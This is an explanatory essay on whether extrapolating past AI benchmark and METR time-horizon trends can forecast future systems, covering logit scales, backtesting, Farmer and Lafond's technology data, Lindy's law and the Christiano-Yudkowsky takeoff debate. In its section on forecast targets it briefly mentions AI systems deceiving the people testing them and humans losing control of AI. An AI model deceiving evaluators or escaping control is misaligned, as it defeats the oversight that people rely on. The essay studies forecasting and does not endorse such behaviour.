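# Can Statistical Extrapolation Forecast New AI Systems, or Only Explain Past Ones?

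## What is being forecast, and with which tools

AI forecasting tries to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it relies on extrapolation, in which a forecaster fits a line or a probability distribution to several years of test results from past systems and extends the pattern to systems that nobody has built yet. People who study AI disagree about how far to trust this method, because new systems often differ from old ones in how developers train them and in what they can do at all.

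In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the evaluation organisation METR, forecast how long a software task the best AI system would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The leading system on METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then stood at about five hours. As Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the figure had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so another year at that rate would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace looked faster, she raised her best guess to 24 hours.

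Cotra extended the trend, with an adjustment, and her forecast soon looked too low. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

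Others decline to extrapolate in this way, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who discuss the question *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. They write that it is easy to find a measure like this that forms a straight line on a graph, but nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill, so people have to run the system to find out. Someone who takes this view can accept that Cotra's figure will reach 20 hours and still deny that anyone can infer from it which abilities the system will have.

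A third method is to model the causes, by estimating the computing power, research effort and data that will go into the next systems and working out the result from those. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, compares this to forecasting an epidemic from how fast the disease replicates and how likely patients are to recover. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems already do at some minimal level, and reasoning from causes much better for tasks they cannot yet do.

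### Four targets

The simplest target is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to many AI systems. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Accuracy on it rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND. Human experts get about 90%. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they no longer distinguish between AI systems once those systems bunch near the top, which forecasters call saturation.

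A time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR reads it off a curve of success rate against task length. Cotra's five hours was a time horizon. The measure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results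 on the rest.

Forecasters usually express the growth of a time horizon as its doubling time, or how long it takes to double. Forecasts are very sensitive to small differences in this number. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days for models since 2023. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach 18 hours after a year at the slower rate and 34 hours at the faster.

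One can also fix the level in advance and forecast the date, though people do not treat this as the same question in reverse. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey report of June 2026, covers both versions for the 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 3 among the public. For when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks, the median answers were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. The groups' dates differed by up to nine years, although their values were within half an hour of each other. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months would, at the same rate, reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Since the experts said 2030, they either expected a marked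 slowdown or did not derive one answer from the other.

Dates are also hard to forecast when the milestone is vague. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast is meaningless without a defined target, an axis along which progress runs (such as calendar time or training computation), and a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed.

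The last target is new behaviour, meaning whether AI systems will do something that earlier ones did not, such as deceive the people testing them. In its account of how well forecasters predicted 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks. The rest covered effects in the world, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. An event that has never happened has no past scores to extrapolate from. Sometimes nobody thinks to ask about the behaviour. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, reproduced by Erdil, lists what AI could and could not do but omits programming, mathematics and image generation.

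### Extending a straight line

Linear analysis means fitting a straight line to past results, usually after rescaling them, and extending the line to predict future results. If the best system scored 10% on a benchmark last year and 30% this year, a line through the raw percentages rises 20 points a year and reaches 110%, an impossible score, in four years.

The usual repair is to change the scale. Write the score as a fraction *p*. Its logit is

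ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A score of 10% has a logit of −2.20 and a score of 30% has one of −0.85, a step of 1.35. Adding the same step each year gives 0.50, 1.85 and 3.20. The inverse formula, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is the logit, turns these back into about 62%, 86% and 96%. In terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows about 3.9-fold every year, and it can go on growing for ever without taking the score past 100%.

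| Year | Line in raw percentages | Line on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (observed) | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 62 |
| 4 | 70 | 86 |
| 5 | 90 | 96 |
| 6 | 110 | 99 |

Both lines match the two observed scores perfectly but are already 12 points apart in the next year, so the scores alone cannot settle which scale is right. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that scores bunch up close to 100% on easy benchmarks and close to zero on hard ones. The argument for the logit is that it spreads both groups out, although scores of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite logits, so an analyst has to move them slightly inward first. Raw percentages also work poorly near zero. Erdil points out that on tasks where current systems all do very badly, such as robotics, a straight line might put saturation decades or even centuries away, which he thinks is not a sensible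 forecast given the history of benchmarks.

Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and the result depends heavily on the scale. If MMLU-Pro were harder by a constant amount, a line relating the two sets of scores would have a slope of one. The slope is 0.98 on the logit scale and 1.31 on the raw scale. An analyst could therefore use the same twelve scores to report either that the gaps between systems stayed the same or that they widened.

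For quantities without a ceiling, forecasters take the plain logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. Forecasters can also build a new scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, so that the trend can still be tracked after any single test stops being useful. On this measure, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. The paper acknowledges that such a forecast does not account for what drives the trend.

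Effective compute is one possible driver. It is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses five times as much computation, with algorithms that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises fifteenfold. A forecaster could put effective compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, but little of the data needed is public. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, only seven have both a published estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon.

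### Drawing on past cases

Extending a trend line gives a single number, while distributional reasoning gives a range of outcomes with probabilities. It treats the next case as a draw from the spread of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. For example, Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If ten comparable benchmarks had lasted 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, seven of the ten would have saturated within two years, so a new one would have a 70% chance of doing the same. If all eleven benchmarks are alike, each is equally likely to last the longest, so the new one would have a one in eleven chance of outlasting the others.

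The 70% figure depends on the cases being alike. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information, but with AI it often does. If the three benchmarks that lasted one year are also the three newest, 70% is probably too low.

Many forecasters combine the two tools by centring their range on or near a trend line. Cotra guessed 24 hours and gave a 60% probability to the range from about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) to about 40 hours (her 80th).

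### Fitting, backtesting and forecasting

A curve can fit past results exactly and still forecast the next one badly. Say a benchmark's best scores over four years were 20, 31, 38 and 51%. The best-fitting straight line passes through 20, 30, 40 and 50%, within two points of every score, and predicts 60% for year five. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all four scores exactly, but it predicts 80% for year five and 135% for year six. If the year-five score turns out to be 61%, the line's forecast is off by one point and the cubic's by 19.

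A retrospective fit, or in-sample fit, measures how well a curve matches the data used to choose it, and the cubic wins by that measure. A backtest fits a method to data up to some past date and scores it on later data. If year four is hidden, a straight line fitted to the first three scores predicts about 48 for it, and the curve through all three points, now a quadratic, predicts 41. The true score was 51, so a forecaster in year four already had a reason to prefer the line.

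Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, borrowed backtesting from finance and applied it to 19 openly available models on 12 datasets of dated questions. They gave each method only the scores from earlier periods and used it to predict the next period's. Repeating the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. With monthly data, repeating the latest month's score cut the error by about a fifth, and linear extrapolation and every other time-series method they tried did better still. Because the models stayed the same while the questions got newer, these results are evidence that recent scores deserve more weight than old ones, but they don't test forecasts about new models.

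Even a good backtest is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the analyst already knows the outcome. An analyst who tries forty methods and publishes the one with the best backtest has made a more elaborate retrospective fit. An advance forecast is recorded before the outcome is known, so the analyst can't choose a method by how well it matches that outcome. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to submit advance forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion by 25 January 2026. Organisers can later grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe.

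An example from early 2026 shows that a curve can fit past data and still forecast poorly. A team at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, to METR's time horizons and argued that a plateau was close. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American policy think tank, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day and that these stayed on the exponential trend. METR had not used an S-curve itself, reasoning that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. One failed forecast does not show that the trend will never level off.

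### Who disagrees, and what depends on it

METR supplies much of the data. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", is one group that uses it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and says people who share the graph often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics object to that inference at least as much as to the trend line itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast that is right about METR's tasks could therefore still be badly wrong about everyday work at an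 AI lab.

The choice of trend also affects how much time governments and companies have to act. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated when AI agents might complete week-long projects, a threshold they connect with AI systems beginning to automate AI research. Agents would reach it in the late 2020s at the long-run doubling time of about seven months, but could reach it as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent pace persists. They also argue that different decisions should depend on different forecast targets. In their view, security measures should follow what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely, while labour and education policy can wait for measurable effects on the economy.

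## The case for extending the trend

Extrapolators argue that extending trend lines like those in AI has forecast other technologies fairly well, with errors whose size can be estimated beforehand, though they rarely claim to know why the lines are straight. They also argue that people who try to predict where a line will bend usually pick a point too early. FAI attributes the repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Most of the evidence for extrapolation comes from outside AI, where the records are longer.

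### A backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for products as different as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They model the logarithm of a product's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it moves by a fixed average amount plus a random shock:

*y*(*i*) = *y*(*i* − 1) + μ + *n*(*i*).

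Here *y*(*i*) is the log cost in year *i*, μ is the drift (negative for a product that gets cheaper), and *n*(*i*) is the shock, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks persist, so if solar panels are unusually expensive one year, the next year's price starts from that higher level. With a fitted regression line, the price would be expected to return to its old path.

To forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last *m* years and add it to the latest value once for every year ahead. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up, and *t* of them have a combined variance of *tK*². The forecaster may also have the slope wrong, since it is an average of only *m* noisy changes. The slope has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and because the forecast uses it *t* times over, it contributes *t*²*K*²/*m*. The standard error of the forecast is therefore

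*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Suppose a measure of AI has six recorded past steps and a *K* of 0.5 doublings. The standard error is 0.5 × √(1 + 1/6), or about 0.54 doublings, one step ahead, and 0.5 × √(3 + 9/6), or about 1.06, three steps ahead. The outcome three steps ahead should therefore land between half and twice the forecast roughly two times in three. Beyond six steps, most of the error comes from not knowing the slope.

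Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula by fitting the model to five yearly changes at a time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding one parameter for this tendency made the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly every horizon, though Farmer and Lafond chose its value to match the errors they had already seen.

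A forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few steps. With six steps, estimating *K* raises the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*, by another two thirds. If AI behaved like the products in the backtest, the two corrections together would raise the example's 1.06 doublings to about 1.9. The range three steps ahead would then run from a quarter of the forecast to nearly four times it.

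The products that improved fastest were also the noisiest. Measured in logs, *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to expect this. METR's time horizon grows faster than any cost in their data fell, with a long-run doubling time of 196 days, so applying the relation to it is itself an extrapolation. It would give a *K* of about 1.4 doublings a year. With six years on record, if the forecast for the end of the next year were 24 hours, as Cotra's was, the actual figure would have a two-in-three chance of falling between roughly 8 and 70 hours, even before allowing for runs of good years. Cotra's own 60% range was 15 to 40 hours.

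Longer records produced better forecasts in this data. Errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised *m* from 4 to 16, which would not happen if technologies often changed pace and made the old figures misleading. This supports trusting METR's whole record over the faster stretch since 2023. But AI may be different, since Cotra leaned towards the faster pace and her forecast still soon looked too low.

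### When knowing the cause adds little

People who prefer to model causes can object that the passage of time doesn't itself make anything cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares the time trend with the experience curve, or Wright's law, which does include a possible cause. It assumes that cost falls by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles, because manufacturers learn by producing.

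Lafond and colleagues backtested the experience curve and the simple time trend on 51 products and technologies. The experience curve had a large advantage because they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, but the two methods did about equally well. For most of the products, cumulative production had grown at a steady exponential rate, and in that case the two methods make the same forecast. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years, then cost falls about 11% a year, and a forecaster can extrapolate that rate without any production data.

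The same reasoning applies to effective compute. If it grows steadily, a line drawn against the date will forecast AI scores about as well as one drawn against effective compute, even if effective compute is what actually drives the scores. The two forecasts will differ when growth in effective compute changes, for example because investors pull out or a government sets limits. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend the time trend for forecasts that assume business as usual and the experience curve for questions about policy, provided that experience really does lower costs.

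### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run public contests, known as the M competitions, to test whether more sophisticated statistical methods forecast better than simple ones, such as extending a straight line. Entrants receive the earlier part of many real data series, such as sales figures, and forecast the later part, which the organisers hold back. Simple methods did well in the first three rounds, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

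The fourth round, in 2018, used 100,000 series and produced somewhat different results. The organisers' report, *The M4 Competition*, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. The biggest surprise was a hybrid of statistics and machine learning by Slawek Smyl of Uber, which was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, describes the same result as a fall in average error from 12.6% to 11.4% after forty years of research by hundreds of scientists. Entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark, and only one of them beat a naive forecast.

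The next round used retail sales data. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) describes series that belong to groups, move together and often drop to zero. Machine-learning methods took the top places, and they could learn from thousands of related products at once. Someone forecasting AI systems has only a handful of short series, which looks more like the conditions under which simple methods were competitive.

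But not every simple method in these competitions extends a straight line. The M4 benchmark averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing, a technique that gives recent values more weight than old ones. One predicts no further change, one continues the recent trend, and one lets the trend fade out. The competitions are therefore good evidence for using plain methods and averaging several of them, but much weaker evidence for extending an exponential trend without letting it fade.

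### Predicting the bend too early

Critics of AI extrapolation often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten agrees, but replies that this does not tell anyone when the curve will bend. The post lists forecasters who expected a bend that did not come. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and they have kept falling. South Korea's may finally have flattened last year, but Colombia's and Chile's had not. Forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* have similarly assumed, year after year, that solar installations would level off just as they were about to grow again. (The post gives the agency a different name.) The S-curve that the University of Pennsylvania team fitted to METR's time horizons is first on the list.

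The post includes these cases because the forecasters were wrong, and it does not count the times when someone correctly predicted a slowdown. Solar power also provides an example of an extrapolation that looks too high. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy, which had averaged 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew at 2.6%. At those rates, solar would rise from 0.22% of the world's energy to 20% in under 14 years, reaching that share in 2027. With a year to go, its share is still only a few per cent. The official forecasters expected growth to slow too soon, while the extrapolation did not allow for any slowdown. Farmer and Lafond did warn that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend, and they gave this forecast no error bars.

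For people who don't know what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average go on for about as long as it already has. The post gives the example of walking past a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have had to arrive right at the end of a very long wait. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

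If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, so the post predicts it will last about seven more. The post gives a 22% chance that the trend will last less than another two years, "assuming a Pareto distribution", but admits not knowing what that assumption means for AI.

We can reconstruct the 22% by assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years if it lasts less than nine years in total, which means more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%.

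A Pareto distribution is more general. It gives a trend that has lasted *T* years a probability of

(*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*a*

of lasting at least *t* more, where the exponent *a* sets how quickly the odds shrink. The random-moment argument corresponds to *a* = 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the mean is infinite. To make the mean seven years, *a* has to be 2, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. The post speaks of seven years both as an average and as a median, so its own wording allows either number.

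| Assumption | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years old, *a* = 1 | 22% | 41% |
| Seven years old, *a* = 2 | 40% | 17% |
| Seven years old, *a* = 0.5 | 12% | 64% |
| Nine years old, *a* = 1 | 18% | 47% |
| Three years old, *a* = 1 | 40% | 23% |
| Same risk every year, median of seven more | 18% | 37% |

The starting date matters as much as the exponent. The post dates GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, to 2017, which would make the trend nine years old. But the post also says that a trend's age should be measured from its last change. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023, and if that counts as a change, the trend was about three years old when the post appeared. Lindy's law also doesn't predict the direction in which a trend will break, so some of the 22% covers futures in which AI progress speeds up.

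The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people may take an interest when the trend is most spectacular or when it first shows signs of slowing. If a process has a fixed limit, the longer it has run, the more likely it is to end soon. The airspeed record, another of the post's examples, rose through several generations of engine until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody has had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

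Still, in every row of the table, the trend has at least a 60% chance of lasting two more years. The assumptions matter far more at ten years, where the chance ranges from 17% to 64%. Lindy's law is therefore a reasonable default for forecasting next year but close to useless for the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten would prefer understanding the process to relying on a default. It argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should offer a model of what will stop it or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default.

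### Why progress might be smooth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offers a reason for trends to hold. When an improvement is obviously valuable, many people look for it, and someone finds the easy gains early. The remaining gains tend to be small and come from many contributors, so the total rises smoothly. A big jump requires a large gain that nobody has found yet, which is most likely in areas where few people have looked.

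*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a simpler version of the argument: if someone can build an impressive thing this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one last year. Christiano has turned this into a testable forecast that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He puts the chance of a sudden takeoff instead at about one in three.

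Board games fit Christiano's account quite well. Chess programs, which many people worked on, improved gradually. Christiano accepts that Go programs jumped when Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, and estimates that the later AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the old trend in Go, but he notes that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before. He gave this explanation after AlphaGo, so it is weaker support than a prediction would have been.

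Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it missed enormous gains that AI companies are actively looking for. Yudkowsky grants part of this but replies that humans were selected for chipping flint and outwitting one another, yet could then build nuclear plants, which suggests that a modest change in design can bring many abilities at once.

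*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that each clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. A few look like gains that nobody had been trying very hard to make. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never found enough demand to fill it. In the First World War, the German army used the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. It fired shells 25 miles up, while the previous record was about one mile.

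Nuclear weapons are much harder for Christiano's argument to explain. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, and armies had not neglected explosives before then. Grace suggests this is partly because, by the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth developing at enormous expense. Even a crowded field can't make a gain early if nobody in it knows the gain is possible. The definition of a crowded field is also somewhat flexible. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships.

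In other cases, a jump in one measure came from steady progress in another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to set a record for the crossing. Grace thinks an observer watching the right trends could plausibly have predicted a similar jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles. This helps extrapolators only if they can pick the right trends beforehand, and critics complain that they pick them afterwards.

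AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that 20 of 38 trends contained at least one jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress. Grace and her colleagues had picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Many of these trends also cover centuries, and a trend with one jump in 200 years is safe to extend for two more years. Christiano's argument therefore gives more support to forecasts over a year or two than to the claim that no large jump will come before AI transforms the economy.

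### Trends that broke, and trends that nobody remembers

Extrapolators concede that trends end and that errors grow the further ahead they forecast. Farmer and Lafond's data contains several clear changes of trend, so the errors they measured include the effects of those changes. They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few of their records are long enough to test this.

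A harder objection is that the famous trends are the ones that lasted. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is famous because it held for decades. Few people remember a trend that broke after six years. Farmer and Lafond's sample is much better than a list of famous cases, but it has the same problem. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the full record showed no statistically significant fall in cost. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known that it would be one of those dropped.

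It isn't obvious how much this matters. The method extends whatever the recent record shows, including a flat or rising cost, so it might have worked well on crude oil or maize, which were also among the 13. I worry more about technologies that improved for several years and then stopped, because a rule that looks at the whole record will tend to remove them. AI forecasters face a similar problem when they decide which measures to extend, since people soon stop discussing a benchmark that no longer shows a clear trend. To avoid this problem, forecasters would have to choose their trends in advance and keep scoring all of them, including those that stop following the earlier pattern.

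## The case that fitted curves only explain the past

The strong version of the claim that fitted curves only explain the past is that a curve fitted to old AI systems is no guide at all to new ones. Most critics of AI extrapolation hold a weaker version, that such a curve is a fair guide for a year or two, and only to quantities that people already measure. On the companion site to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that extending a line that has been steady for many years often works reasonably well for another year or two. Yudkowsky had taken the same position in late 2021, when he and Christiano debated whether AI progress would be smooth. He said that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight lines wherever they could find any.

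### Measures chosen afterwards

If someone plots enough measures of past progress, some will look smooth by chance. If one measure in twenty looks like a straight line by luck, a person who tries thirty unrelated measures has a 79% chance of finding at least one such line, and can raise that chance by changing the period, the scale or the set of systems. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people who expect gradual progress do something like this without noticing. After each surprise, he said, they find some quantity that had been rising steadily all along, and he thought they could do the same after an AI catastrophe.

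*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Anyone who later works out the right measure will see that IQ tripled in both years, but nobody had that measure when a forecast would have been useful.

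Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued over a real case, the game of Go. By Christiano's account, Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is the usual unit of handicap). The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, which is roughly on trend. A later version gained about eight more stones, and Christiano at first put it five or six years ahead of the trend.

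Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight because they made the jump look small. He preferred Elo ratings, which rate chess and Go players from the results of their games. Christiano's stones turned out to be Elo differences, at 230 points each, but his answer still changed when he redid the calculation. The later version stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he said seven to nine years, and finally ten. Most of these revisions went against Christiano's own side, so he was hardly picking numbers to suit himself. But he got answers ranging from five to eleven years from the same few figures, so those figures can't establish much.

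The best reply is that the Go trend was on record before AlphaGo. Christiano's chart dated from 2014. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and wrote that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. The extrapolation was badly wrong, and readers could tell because Bostrom had named his measure in advance. Doing so prevents a forecaster from choosing a measure after the fact, which is the freedom Yudkowsky complains about.

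Christiano asked Yudkowsky to commit to predictions in advance too. If smooth measures are easy to find only in hindsight, trends that gradualists name in advance should break more often than gradualists expect. Christiano offered to bet on this and suggested several trends. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano should first publish his own picture of the next five years, though the two later recorded opposing forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

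A Swedish association regularly publishes ratings of chess programs, so nobody had to search for a measure of progress in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the best program's rating at the end of each year and found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, though one in 2008 was equal to four years.

Critics can also misremember what surprised people. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and he counted this against them. Other participants checked two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, and found that the forecasts were about 65% just before the match. AlphaGo's win over the European champion was public by then and gave forecasters a strong hint, so the 65% doesn't show that the old trend line was right. But it does remove one of Yudkowsky's examples of forecasters being surprised.

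### What a good fit is evidence of

Shmueli (2010) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that only new or held-back data can test a prediction. She calls it a common misconception that a model will predict well if it has a high R², the share of the variation in the data that it accounts for. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, but only seven had done proper predictive modelling or testing. By this standard, an R² of 0.98 on METR's past time horizons would be weak evidence about next year's.

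Shmueli gives no comfort to people who would replace curves with causes, though. By explaining, she means testing a theory of what causes what. A line of scores against dates contains no cause, so she would call it a description, and strictly speaking it doesn't explain the past either. She also shows that a model with the wrong causes can predict better than the true one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

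noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form. Estimation variance comes from having to work out the model's numbers from limited data. Leaving out a real influence adds bias, but the analyst then has one number fewer to estimate. When the omitted part has a single coefficient β, the simpler model predicts better if

σ² > β²*S*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *S* measures how much the omitted variable moves independently of the ones that the analyst keeps.

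Suppose an AI time horizon is growing superexponentially, so its logarithm curves gently upward, and a forecaster has six yearly readings, each with a random error of about half a doubling. The omitted term is then the square of time, and *S* comes to 37.3, so a straight line forecasts better on average than a fitted curve whenever β is below 0.5/√37.3, or about 0.08. Growth speeds up by twice β each year, so the line still forecasts better if growth has risen from 2 doublings a year to nearly 2.8 over the five years between the first and last readings. With twelve yearly readings, the line forecasts better only if growth has risen by less than about 0.3 doublings a year over the whole record. A forecaster with a short and noisy record can therefore have good reason to use a straight line even when the trend is known to curve.

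Shmueli also gives practical examples. Oil prices help explain air fares, but to forecast fares from them you first have to forecast the price of oil. In a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films, one of the eventual winning teams found that details of actors and directors explained some of the customers' behaviour but didn't improve its best predictions at all, whereas blending several simpler models did.

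Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it, which means fitting a result that was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips that land in no apparent order, recites them, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another correctly predicts all 99 in advance and also predicts heads for the hundredth. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more. The chance of guessing all 99 flips is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so that person probably has a method.

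Some philosophers, including Ronald Giere, have held that data cannot support a hypothesis built to fit them. This view is the closest thing to the strong version of the critics' claim. Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black fits the draws by construction, and the draws also support it very well. So the fact that a hypothesis was built from the data is not in itself an objection to it.

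But Howson's example depends on knowing that every draw works the same way, and nobody knows this about successive AI systems. John Worrall's account fits the AI case better. He argues that when someone uses data to set an adjustable number in a theory, the data support the version with that number only if there is independent reason to believe the theory. A forecaster can learn from METR's record that the doubling time has been 196 days, but the record supports using that figure for next year only if the forecaster also has some reason to expect exponential growth to continue.

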